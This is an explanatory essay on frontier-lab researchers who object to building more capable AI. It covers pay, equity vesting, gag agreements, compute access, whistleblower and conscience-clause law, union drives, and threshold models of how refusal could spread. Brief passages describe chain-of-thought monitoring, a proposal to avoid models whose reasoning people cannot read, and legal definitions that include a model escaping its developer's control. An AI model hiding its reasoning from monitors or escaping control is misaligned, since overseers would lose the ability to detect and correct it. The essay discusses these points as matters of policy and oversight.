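Later findings are mixed. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023), in *The price of reputation*, also found that total pay was higher in the same three industries and rose faster with company performance than at other firms. But *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* describes research that found no significant difference in pay and no lasting damage to directors' careers, and contrasts this with the American result. Even if the American figures are right, the tobacco companies filled their posts at a cost that was tiny compared with their revenue.

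### What the labs pay

Meta raised the top pay for AI researchers in 2025, when it was hiring for its new superintelligence division. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior roles came with such offers. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description. He joined Meta that October.

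Few people get offers like these, but ordinary staff are also paid very well. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, against an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. Pay differs greatly between a star researcher and an office manager, but the average is still 7.5 times the $200,000 premium in the invented example.

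Anthropic has not published a comparable average. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered research engineers base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 or more, plus shares. Dario Amodei said he would not match Meta's offers to individuals because Anthropic pays people at the same level alike. He also said that many of his staff had turned Meta down without a counter-offer. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

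These sums don't show how much of the pay, if any, is compensation for guilt. The labs pay so much mainly because few people have the skills and investors have given the labs a lot of money. But the wage model predicts that a company people regard as more responsible can keep staff for less. Anthropic's experience fits this, although the rising value of its shares also gave people a reason to stay. If the model is right, researchers' worries about superintelligence help the lab with the best reputation for safety to build it, by lowering that lab's wage bill.

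### Shares that a leaver gives up

Much of this pay comes as shares that employees earn gradually, a process called vesting. A typical grant vests over four years, with nothing in the first 12 months, and anyone who leaves forfeits the unvested part. OpenAI cut the waiting period to six months in April 2025 and abolished it for new recruits that December, according to Fortune (2025), and xAI reportedly made a change similar to OpenAI's April one. The companies did this to attract people, but it also makes quitting early less expensive. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months when he resigned, so under the usual 12-month rule he would have left with no shares.

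Unvested shares give employees a stronger reason to stay when the company's value is rising. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. By September 2026 it was preparing a stock-market listing at a price that, according to Nolan, could approach $2 trillion, about 32 times as much. At that price, a $1 million grant of shares made to an engineer in March 2025 on a four-year vesting schedule would be worth about $32 million, or a little less after allowing for new shares issued since. After 18 months, $20 million of it would still be unvested, though the engineer may have joined thinking that quitting would cost $1 million at most.

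Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash, so the labs arrange occasional sales. OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. In an Anthropic buyback in March 2025, people reportedly needed two years' service to take part and could sell a fifth of their holding, up to $2 million. Someone with 20 months' service and growing doubts could therefore gain a lot by staying another four months.

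A stock market listing would let staff sell their shares whenever they liked, usually after a lock-up of about six months. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was aiming to list as early as mid-October, while OpenAI's plan, with a target valuation above $1 trillion, was slipping towards 2027. The prospect of a listing gives people a strong reason to stay, but many will be rich enough to do what they like once they can sell. Schneider's participants spent more on reducing harm when their wages were higher. Some newly rich researchers might refuse frontier work for the same reason, and others would no doubt start their own companies.

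Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows what a refusal can cost someone who isn't yet rich. When he left OpenAI in 2024, his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he put at around 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's exit terms put those shares at risk if he didn't promise silence. He refused, expecting to lose them, but kept them because OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. A colleague with a mortgage and the same doubts might reasonably have promised silence, and the public would not have heard those doubts.

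### Giving the money away

Many of Anthropic's early staff believe in giving much of their income to charity. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of its co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that Anthropic would match staff donations.

People who plan to give their shares away have less of a selfish reason to stay, but the donations give them a moral one. Suppose a researcher's shares vest at $1 million a year, she gives away half, and the company matches it. If she quit, charities would lose $1 million a year. She might find it easier to give up the $500,000 she keeps than the money that goes to charity.

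Donors could also use the money to support people who leave. A fund that paid two years' salary to any researcher who resigned on principle would make refusal more affordable for those with small savings. However, organisations that depend on gifts of Anthropic shares have an interest in Anthropic's success, and might hesitate to call its work disreputable.

### Compute as pay in kind

Researchers also value access to the labs' computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, which is more than $1 million for each of the 4,000 employees it had a year later. An academic with eight high-end chips running all year has about $175,000 worth of compute, at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, and probably shares it with students.

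In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, and only about one in ten had access to the Nvidia H100, then the standard chip for training large models. Epoch found that companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracks rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Most of the best-known models also come from companies. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, credited industry with nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025. Researchers go where the computing power and pay are. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and about the same share into academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia.

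Researchers can take their equity with them when they leave a lab, but not their access to its compute. A researcher with $20 million in the bank can afford to resign but can't buy the chance to experiment on next year's strongest model. This may be why some very rich people stay at the labs, much as curiosity kept Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos. After a lab goes public, access to compute may do more than shares to keep senior staff.

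Governments have tried to narrow the gap in computing power between academia and companies. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation's pilot of a National AI Research Resource has given academics time on public and donated machines. New York State and several universities are building a shared centre called Empire AI. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, while xAI had about 200,000 at its first Memphis site that year.

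An objector doesn't need as much compute as xAI, though. Someone who refuses to make models more capable can still study the weights released by companies such as Meta and Alibaba, test defences, or look for ways to interpret what a model is doing. A few dozen good chips are enough for much of that work. Public machines could therefore support many people who want to leave capabilities research, but they offer little to people who think safety research has to happen on the strongest models.

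### LawZero and other places to go

Refusal would be easier if more employers outside the frontier labs could offer interesting work, reasonable pay and decent computing power. Bengio presents LawZero as such an employer. It has no shareholders, and he writes that it plans to raise billions more on top of the $200 million from Canada and Germany. He tells the labs' researchers that it lacks time "and people like you".

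The $200 million would cover about 12 days of OpenAI's 2025 stock awards. Half of it would let LawZero employ about 110 people for three years, at a full cost of $300,000 each a year. The other half would rent roughly 1,500 high-end chips around the clock for the same period, which is generous for a university group but far too few for a frontier lab. The same split of $2 billion would fund about 1,100 jobs, close to the number of lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter on its first day. So even if Bengio raises billions, LawZero could offer jobs to about as many people as have said publicly that they want the option of a slower pace, but not to most of the industry.

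Other employers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The UK's AI Security Institute can test companies' models before release and pays well for a government body, but its senior researchers earn perhaps £145,000. An OpenAI employee on average stock pay who moved there would take a cut of more than $1 million a year. Plenty of scientists accept low pay for work they believe in, and the studies Nyborg reviews suggest they would be unusually cooperative colleagues. But people are less likely to take a job that offers both less money and much less compute, and the employers that can offer plenty of both are mostly companies building frontier AI.

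### Work visas

For researchers from abroad, the benefits of a job can include the right to stay in the country. An H-1B holder with 60 days to find a new job may not have time to wait for a small non-profit that has never sponsored anyone. If the previous employer had begun an application for permanent residence, the new one usually has to start again, although a worker whose petition the government has already approved generally keeps their place in the queue. For people born in India, the wait can be more than a decade.

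American visa rules make some moves easier. Universities and their affiliated non-profits are exempt from the yearly cap on H-1B visas, so they can hire at any time without entering the lottery. The $100,000 fee that President Trump imposed on new H-1B petitions in September 2025, initially for a year, targeted workers outside the country, and officials later said it did not apply to people changing status inside it. The fee made recruiting from abroad harder for everyone, but a university would find it much harder to pay than OpenAI would.

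Another country could also take in researchers who want to leave their lab. When Canada offered open work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders in the United States in July 2023, applications reached the cap in under two days. LawZero's base in Montreal may therefore appeal to a foreign researcher in San Francisco who would otherwise have to choose between staying at the lab and returning home.

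## How employers and the law treat objectors

A researcher who stays in the job but refuses part of the work depends on the employer's tolerance. Most employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

### What the labs promise

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that gives staff an anonymous hotline, confirms that they may go to government agencies and forbids retaliation. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection for people who used it. Google has said that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

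These promises cover staff who report a problem but give them no right to decline an assignment. A researcher with doubts can ask for a transfer, which a company short of skilled people has good reason to grant. Leo Gao avoided capabilities work at OpenAI without any formal right to do so. But a manager can refuse a transfer, and if it is granted, somebody else does the work that the objector thought nobody should do.

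### Agreements to keep quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who didn't sign could lose their vested equity. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it.

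The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. The Spokesman-Review reported that its 13 signers included current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They asked the companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
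- let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after every other channel has failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it deals mainly with illegal conduct and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a critic complained that they had written about a confidentiality agreement instead of the dangers, but the agreement had stopped people from describing those dangers.

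In October 2026 it became known that Google DeepMind had a similar clause in some British contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit over Google's military work, posted the text and said that it "forbids any criticism forever". Sofia Liguori complained about the clause the same day. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who left, and Google later removed the lifelong part for new recruits. British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health. One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people. It could do that even if no court would uphold it, since few people want to pay a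 lawyer to check whether it is enforceable.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some new designs would let models reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. Balesni discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive.

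On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on secrets, and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

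They each recall a different reason:

- Korbak says managers told him that he had breached trust by using unsanctioned channels to contact a third party. OpenAI had put him on the team working with METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack.
- Balesni says it was for talking too much to outside safety organisations. He maintains that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from what he shared.
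- Wang says managers accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to host independent auditors. They also warned that such abrupt dismissals were chilling the company's open culture, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

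Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks the stated reasons were weak and probably a pretext. OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was, so outsiders can't check whether he is right. The company may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets. But its spokeswoman undermined one of the stated reasons by telling the *Journal* that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. She also said that Signal, though unapproved, was not the only reason for the dismissals.

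The three had argued for a policy, partly through channels the company had opened, and none had refused a task. Their dismissal may deter colleagues from speaking up, whatever the true reason for it. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called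 "absolutely false". Employers rarely cite dissent as grounds for dismissal, so how well a law against retaliation protects objectors depends on who must prove the motive.

### What the whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to protect whistleblowers at frontier labs specifically. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general labour law. The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

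| Law | Who is covered | What they can report, and to whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act; to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act | Court orders and lawyers' fees |
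| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; to a supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU AI Act with the whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act; to the employer or the authorities, and to the public in some cases | Compensation and protection from retaliation |
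| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security flaw, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger; to managers, regulators or Congress | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence would qualify. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and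 give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

SB 53, however, covers few of the people who build the models. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have been a covered employee. He also took his case to the press, which is not on the law's list of permitted recipients. Korbak and Balesni did work on safety, but METR and Redwood are private organisations and not on the list either. Balesni's conversations with an executive and a board member might count if he could show that he was reporting a specific danger. A general argument that the industry should avoid a type of model might not be specific enough.

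The EU directive gives more protection to people who go public. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that then dismisses them must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so a researcher who thinks a company is complying with the AI Act and still endangering everyone has no breach to report.

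Congress could also weaken the state laws. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated privately by Anthropic, that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. He doesn't list whistleblower protection among the powers states would lose, but employees would have less to report if labs no longer had these duties. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting states.

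SB 53, the directive and the federal bill protect people who pass on information, so they don't cover a pretraining researcher who only refuses to start a training run. California's general labour law lets employees refuse to break the law, so an engineer could decline to falsify a safety report that SB 53 requires. That protection doesn't extend to refusing to train a more capable model, because the training is legal.

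New York's Section 740 goes further by also protecting an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee reasonably believes to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Someone in a frontier lab's New York office could try to rely on this, but they would have to show that a particular project was dangerous, and a court might regard a 10% chance that some later model kills everyone as too speculative. Still, of these laws, Section 740 comes closest to a right to refuse, though the legislature wrote it without AI in mind.

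### Conscience clauses in medicine and prisons

American health workers have had an explicit right to refuse some work on grounds of conscience since 1973. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide that year, Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. Hospitals that receive certain federal funds may not fire or demote staff for refusing, on religious or moral grounds, to help with an abortion or sterilisation. Under a later, broader clause, nobody has to assist in any part of a health service or research activity funded by the federal health department if doing so would violate their religious beliefs or moral convictions. A laboratory technician on a grant from that department could therefore refuse an experiment on moral grounds without showing that it was illegal or dangerous.

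Federal law similarly lets employees of state prison departments and the Federal Bureau of Prisons refuse to attend or help with a federal execution if it conflicts with their moral or religious convictions.

These rights can be hard to enforce. Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, a nurse at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, said the hospital forced her to assist in an abortion in 2009. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Church Amendments did not allow her to sue, so under that law she could only complain to the federal health department.

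Refusal can also leave a patient without care, which is the main argument against conscience clauses. Frontier labs have no patients, so a clause for AI researchers would be easier to justify in that respect, but it would be harder to draft. A hospital can list the operations that a nurse may refuse and put another nurse on the shift, but hundreds of people contribute to one training run, and an objector might end up refusing most of the job. Congress would also need a way to apply the clause to the labs, since it attached the Church Amendments to public money. It could make a conscience clause a condition of government AI contracts, which several labs now hold.

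Title VII of the Civil Rights Act may already give American objectors another form of protection. It requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this would impose a substantial cost. The agency that enforces it treats moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold religious ones. This test comes from Vietnam-era cases about refusing the draft. A pacifist at an AI company might well win a transfer away from weapons work. A researcher who objects because of a forecast about superintelligence would have more trouble, because a court might treat the forecast as a scientific or political opinion.

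### Acting together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, passed in 1935, protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The Supreme Court applied this protection in 1962 to seven non-union workers who walked out of a freezing machine shop. Most managers fall outside the act, which would exclude many senior researchers who lead teams. The action must also have some connection with the workers' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Court held that the act can protect political advocacy through channels outside the workplace, but accepted that at some point the connection becomes too weak for the act to apply.

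In April 2024 Google fired 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. The workers' group later put the total at about 50. Google said the fired workers had disrupted its offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, but HR NEWS found no public record of an outcome. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers may fire workers who occupy the workplace, so the people who joined the sit-ins had a weaker case than any who had only supported them.

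Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, argued in November 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that safety-minded staff should use these rights. He thinks they don't need an official union, which has to win a secret ballot. Two employees who call themselves the "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough to count as acting together, he says, and the company could not fire them for belonging to it or planning demands. They could strike over whistleblower protection, the size of safety teams or outside audits, because these affect their working conditions. He argues that they could also strike over recursive self-improvement, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs, and that this issue might attract colleagues who don't fear extinction.

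Alexander also proposes agreements between staff at rival labs. If OpenAI wanted to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and Altman said that Anthropic would otherwise build one first, OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried it. If they said yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Companies that made such a deal directly would risk an antitrust case, but agreements between workers get less scrutiny. He suggests that two unions could eventually negotiate the beginnings of a pause, which a government could build on.

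Alexander acknowledges that companies can hire permanent replacements for strikers, and that staff who strike over something unrelated to their jobs lose their protection against dismissal. He doubts that a court would accept extinction as a workplace issue, since it would harm everyone else as much. He also thinks the deal between the two labs' staff may be only borderline legal, especially if it looked like a private arrangement between Altman and Amodei. That worry has a precedent in a 1945 Supreme Court ruling that an electricians' union in New York had lost its antitrust exemption by conspiring with employers to keep out competitors' goods. Alexander would welcome borderline cases anyway, because the publicity would help and a lawsuit might last longer than the time left before AGI.

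The labour board has generally held that the act doesn't protect a "partial strike", in which people stay at work, draw their pay and refuse only some of their duties. Workers who walk out completely have more protection. The conditional pledge would let signers come to work and do only safety research, but that would be legally riskier than staying at home.

Alexander's main argument, which doesn't depend on the law, is that companies will not fire dozens of top researchers who are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly impossible to replace. The October dismissals suggest that this protection has limits, because OpenAI fired three prominent people at once and stood by the decision despite the bad publicity. But those three worked on safety. A strike by the people who run OpenAI's largest training projects would hurt the company much more, though they have shown less interest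 in striking.

Alexander says that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is helping interested employees and considering different forms of organisation. For people who want to disclose something or resign, he recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice. He warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and that someone who complains internally before leaking is easy to identify.

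### The union drive at DeepMind

Organising has gone furthest at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there voted to seek recognition for the CWU and Unite. Some outlets reported that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that there had been no general vote of employees. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the members wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries using its AI, restore its promise on weapons and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which would be a contractual conscience clause.

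Union organisers at Google have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would come to work but stop improving core products such as Gemini. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee described this as a possible response if Google ignored the union as it had ignored petitions. People who feared superintelligence would want to stop the same work, though these organisers are mostly protesting about Gaza and the Pentagon.

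On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official who called the company's approach a "box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

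By 1 December, DeepMind staff expected to vote soon on whether to unionise. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent about 1,200 people if more of them voted yes than no. The company argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts it accepts. This roughly describes its legal duty, because an employer in Britain that has to recognise a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, and the organisers hope it will, because its researchers are so hard to replace.

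One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American lab staff care more about existential risk than about military contracts, and that this concern might be enough for them to start their own union movement. But only 1.3% of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, according to *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, an essay by the law professor Kate Andrias in Deccan Herald.

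## Whether scattered refusals could become a norm of the field

Most professional norms form without a vote, as members watch their colleagues and adjust. A few people who refuse a kind of work may set the standard for everyone or remain eccentrics, depending partly on how many colleagues each member needs to see refuse before refusing too.

### Thresholds

The standard account comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Their two actions set off the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

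If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and nobody joins in. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

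Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that for everyone to join, for every number L of people already acting, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. In the altered crowd this fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. A group can therefore fail to act even if its members are very willing. If all 100 have a threshold of 1, they are far more willing than Granovetter's crowd, whose average threshold is 49.5, but none of them will act because each is waiting for somebody else to start.

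People don't follow their thresholds this exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or failing to act on time. One missing person then mattered much less, and some groups with nobody willing to go first got started anyway. The randomness helped larger groups more. The AI field has thousands of members, so the spread of refusals probably doesn't depend on one engineer's willingness to refuse, though a wide gap in the thresholds could still stop it.

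Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than those with it. Lab researchers on work visas, or with most of their shares unvested, would similarly need to see more people refuse before they did. Some have said roughly what their thresholds are. The Anthropic researcher said he would probably quit if large fractions of other labs' staff felt as he did, which is a high threshold. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked lab employees who feared signing the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence to tell him how many colleagues would have to sign before they would.

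### People who hide what they think

Thresholds are hard to observe because people conceal their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model each person's private view, x, runs from 0 (content with things as they are) to 1 (wants them changed), and S is the share of people whom they expect to support change openly. They support it openly themselves when

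F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is the standing they gain among supporters of change, f is the standing they gain among defenders of the existing order, and N is the satisfaction of saying what they think. All three functions are increasing. People ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one ordinary person's voice hardly changes it.

Suppose that each person gets 10 points times the share of the population on the side they publicly take, plus 6 points times the match between what they say and what they believe. Someone who wholly wants change will then speak up only if they expect more than 20% of people to do so, and someone evenly torn only if they expect more than 50%. If everyone privately wants change but expects only 10% to say so, everyone stays silent.

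Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who publicly predicted the monarchy's collapse, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later explained the 1989 collapse of communist governments the same way in *Now out of Never*. In each case the regime looked strong because people had hidden their dislike of it, and its fall seemed inevitable only in hindsight.

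There are some signs that people in the AI field conceal their objections. An employee of a top AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences, and nearly a quarter of the first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names. But Kuran's theory is better at explaining surprises after they happen than at predicting them, and campaigners are tempted to assume that a field where few people object publicly has many hidden objectors.

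### Experiments on tipping points

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority must be to change a group's convention. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members paired off at random, saw a picture of a face and separately typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed the same alternative name.

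The confederates made up between 15% and 35% of a group. In the five groups where they were 21% or fewer, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they were 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted the new name. One group where the new name failed and one where it succeeded differed by a single confederate. The researchers warned that 25% is not universal. Their model gives different values if, for example, people remember more past rounds.

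There are stronger reasons to doubt that a quarter of AI researchers could turn refusal into a norm. Players in the naming game didn't care which name won, so they lost nothing by switching once others had. The confederates lost no income by holding out, but an objector can lose a salary and shares. The few players who kept the old name lost money, whereas the few researchers who keep working at a frontier lab may earn more because their skills become scarcer. Refusal would become easier to sustain as it spread only if colleagues' disapproval of those who kept working grew faster than their pay.

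*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, reports another experiment, in which 54 groups of 20 people repeatedly chose between two options and paid a penalty whenever they differed from the majority. At first everyone earned more from the old option, but over time nearly everyone came to prefer the new one, and they all knew how this process worked. The researchers set the penalties so that switching paid off only once a given share of the group had switched.

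| Condition | Groups that changed |
|---|---|
| 43% had to leave first | 0 of 6 |
| Members chose the penalties themselves | 1 of 6 |
| Larger gains or smaller penalties, so that 30% or 23% was enough | 11 of 12 |
| 43% again, but with a poll or precise information about what members preferred | 10 of 12 |

In the groups where change needed 43% of members, no more than 20% ever broke away. The poll let members expect that others would move, without making the new option more rewarding. If the result carries over, a trustworthy count of how many lab staff would refuse could do more than further argument, and the conditional pledge's running total would provide one. Smaller penalties also worked, which favours legal protection for objectors and money for people who leave. The groups that changed also relied on a few members who kept choosing the new option at their own expense.

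These were still small groups playing for modest sums. Almost everyone in them eventually wanted the same thing, whereas many people in AI don't want the work to stop.

### How much support there is

In the most recent survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the results, reports that nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems to be developed more slowly. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 40% figure.

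AI Impacts' latest survey and the one Sandle reported used different questions and samples, so the three surveys can't show a trend. But all three surveys suggest that a large minority, and perhaps a majority, would welcome a slower pace.

A norm needs people who care a lot about this particular danger, and there are probably fewer of them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London study in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Researchers who mainly worry about something else might support a pause, but few would give up a career over the risk of extinction.

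Wanting a slower pace is also very different from refusing an assignment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers of the July 2026 letter, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter's organisers for making it about as strong as they could without losing signers. The letter's cautious wording makes it weak evidence of how many would support a stronger demand.

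The labs have not said how many of their staff could have signed. The roughly 1,300 signers would be 13% of 10,000 staff or 26% of 5,000. The higher figure is about the share that changed a group's agreed name for something in Centola's experiments, but the signers had only taken the easiest action available, with their employers' approval.

The letter also gained few signatures after it appeared, even though people could see that over a thousand colleagues had signed. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,224 when Zvi wrote about it a day later, and a little over 1,300 by September. Perhaps the organisers had already reached most of the people willing to sign, or people saw no point in adding a name to a long list.

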